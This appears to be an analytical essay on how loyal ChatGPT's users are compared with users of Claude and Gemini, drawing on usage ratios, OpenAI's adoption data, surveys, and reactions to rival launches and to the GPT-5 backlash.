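Cohen and colleagues measured what share of an app's monthly users open it on an average day. In December 2025 the figure was 43.5% for ChatGPT's phone app, 19.5% for Claude's and 17% for Gemini's. The average monthly user therefore opened ChatGPT on 13 days out of 30, Claude on about six and Gemini on about five. The figure for Facebook was about 58% when it reached a billion users.

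Evans looked at similar habits in February 2026 and thought ChatGPT's user base "seems really fragile". Only 5% of users paid. Many more American teenagers used it at most a few times a week than used it several times a day. He thought the 80% of users who sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025 were not using it enough to notice how it differed from its rivals.

An average of 13 days of use a month is consistent with this if a minority uses ChatGPT heavily. If 30% of the app's users opened it every day and the rest opened it about six days a month, the average would be about 13. ChatGPT could then be a daily habit for a few hundred million people and an occasional tool for most of the others.

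The figure of 1,000 messages may also understate how engaged people are. ChatGPT was growing fast in 2025, and someone who joined in October and sent eight messages a day would have sent only about 740 by the end of the year. Evans acknowledged that use had probably grown during the year.

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled one in 1,000 accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and sorted their messages into 53 categories.

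These figures are weaker evidence of loyalty than they look. The number of tasks is a running total of everything a person has ever tried, so it never falls. Someone who asked for a poem in November and a budget in March counts as having doubled their range, even if they haven't used the assistant since. The data also ends on May 31, so only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of the period could have been users for six months.

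The biggest gap in the data concerns people who stopped using the assistant. OpenAI left out anyone who sent no messages in the first four weeks, and it doesn't explain how the average treats people who quit later. Suppose 100 people each send two messages a day at first. Six months later, 40 have quit and the other 60 send three a day. Each remaining user sends 50% more than before, but the group's total has fallen from 200 messages a day to 180.

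OpenAI's earlier study has the same limitation. ChatGPT users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and more than 2.6 billion a year later, but much of the recent growth came from new sign-ups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reveals how people really use ChatGPT*.

The June data weakens Evans's argument on one point. He thought someone who couldn't find a use for ChatGPT this week might not find one after OpenAI improved the model, but OpenAI's figures suggest at least some people find more uses with time. The rise in paying users since February also supports this. Neither result shows how many occasional users, the group Evans was most worried about, still use ChatGPT a year later.

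### When users had a reason to leave

The protests over GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025 are the closest thing to a test of how unhappy ChatGPT users react. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, citing The Information, reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed that fall after the backlash, and adds that competition had also increased. But the number of weekly users never seems to have dropped for long. It rose from over 700 million at the end of July 2025 to over 900 million the following February. Either few people left, or newcomers more than replaced them.

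Yellow's *ChatGPT Hits One Billion Monthly App Users* reports that Claude gained users faster after at least one backlash against ChatGPT in 2026, but doesn't say how many people switched or later went back. A loss that barely changes ChatGPT's figures can be a very large gain for a smaller company. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in February was nine million people, as many as used Claude's phone app in August 2025, by Similarweb's estimate. A year later, Claude's app had 157 million monthly users.

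Cohen and colleagues looked at what happened to ChatGPT when a rival released something better. They compared the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches by six companies between May 2023 and December 2025. The number of people using any of the assistants each day rose by about 13.7% on average. After Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled and ChatGPT's also grew.

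They conclude that launches bring new people to AI assistants and take few users from rivals. This is encouraging for ChatGPT, but the evidence is limited. Many of the 30-day periods overlapped, and the market was growing quickly anyway. If a million people left ChatGPT for Claude in a month when five million others joined ChatGPT, its total would still rise by four million. The data also ends before Claude's months of fastest growth.

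Following the same people over time would show much more. When Meta removed ChatGPT from WhatsApp in January 2026, more than 50 million people had used it there, and OpenAI could count how many of those who had linked an account later used its own app. An outage would be an even better test, because it affects heavy and light users alike and has nothing to do with which assistant is improving faster. If ChatGPT failed for a day and many of its users turned to Gemini, researchers could check how many were still using Gemini a month later. A high number would mean that people had stayed with ChatGPT mostly out of habit, and that one day without it was enough to break that habit.

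### Habit and brand

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued that habit and brand can be enough to keep ChatGPT's users without a network effect. Most people first used an AI assistant through ChatGPT, and many use its name for the whole category. Once they are used to opening it, a rival has to be noticeably better before they consider switching.

Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that ChatGPT holds its position because it introduced most consumers to AI assistants, which gave it a brand that competitors have struggled to displace. They found that Google's distribution got people to install Gemini but had not yet led them to use it regularly.

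*Beyond Benchmarks* provides some evidence that habit plays a role. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had switched to it from a competitor. That is a big gap, since the survey found no reliable difference between the average ratings of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. But it could also arise because people who have already left one assistant are harder to please, or because those who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had stopped using it before the survey.

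Zou's results on trust suggest that a brand has the most influence on people who haven't yet compared products. ChatGPT has a better reputation than Claude among people who don't use them, but 59% of the 592 people who ranked both placed Claude higher. Among people who ranked Gemini against ChatGPT, 60% put ChatGPT first.

A rival's brand can also grow quickly. In February Evans wrote that Claude had "close to zero consumer awareness". By June, 79% of the AI users in Zou's survey had heard of it, although these users were probably better informed than the public. ChatGPT itself had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, according to Cohen and colleagues.

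Habit should do more to keep daily users on ChatGPT than occasional users, but daily users are also more likely to notice when another assistant is better at their work. Enough of both groups have stayed for ChatGPT to keep growing while several good rivals were free to try.

Most of the record on user loyalty comes from people asking AI assistants questions in conversation. Agents work differently enough that users may have to learn something new whichever company they choose, and people are easier to win over when they are learning something new. Lotus lost its lead in spreadsheets during the move to Windows, when its users faced the same kind of choice. OpenAI extended dots to its cheapest plan with an agent only in December 2026, so there is no record yet of whether people who rely on ChatGPT for answers will also choose it as their agent.
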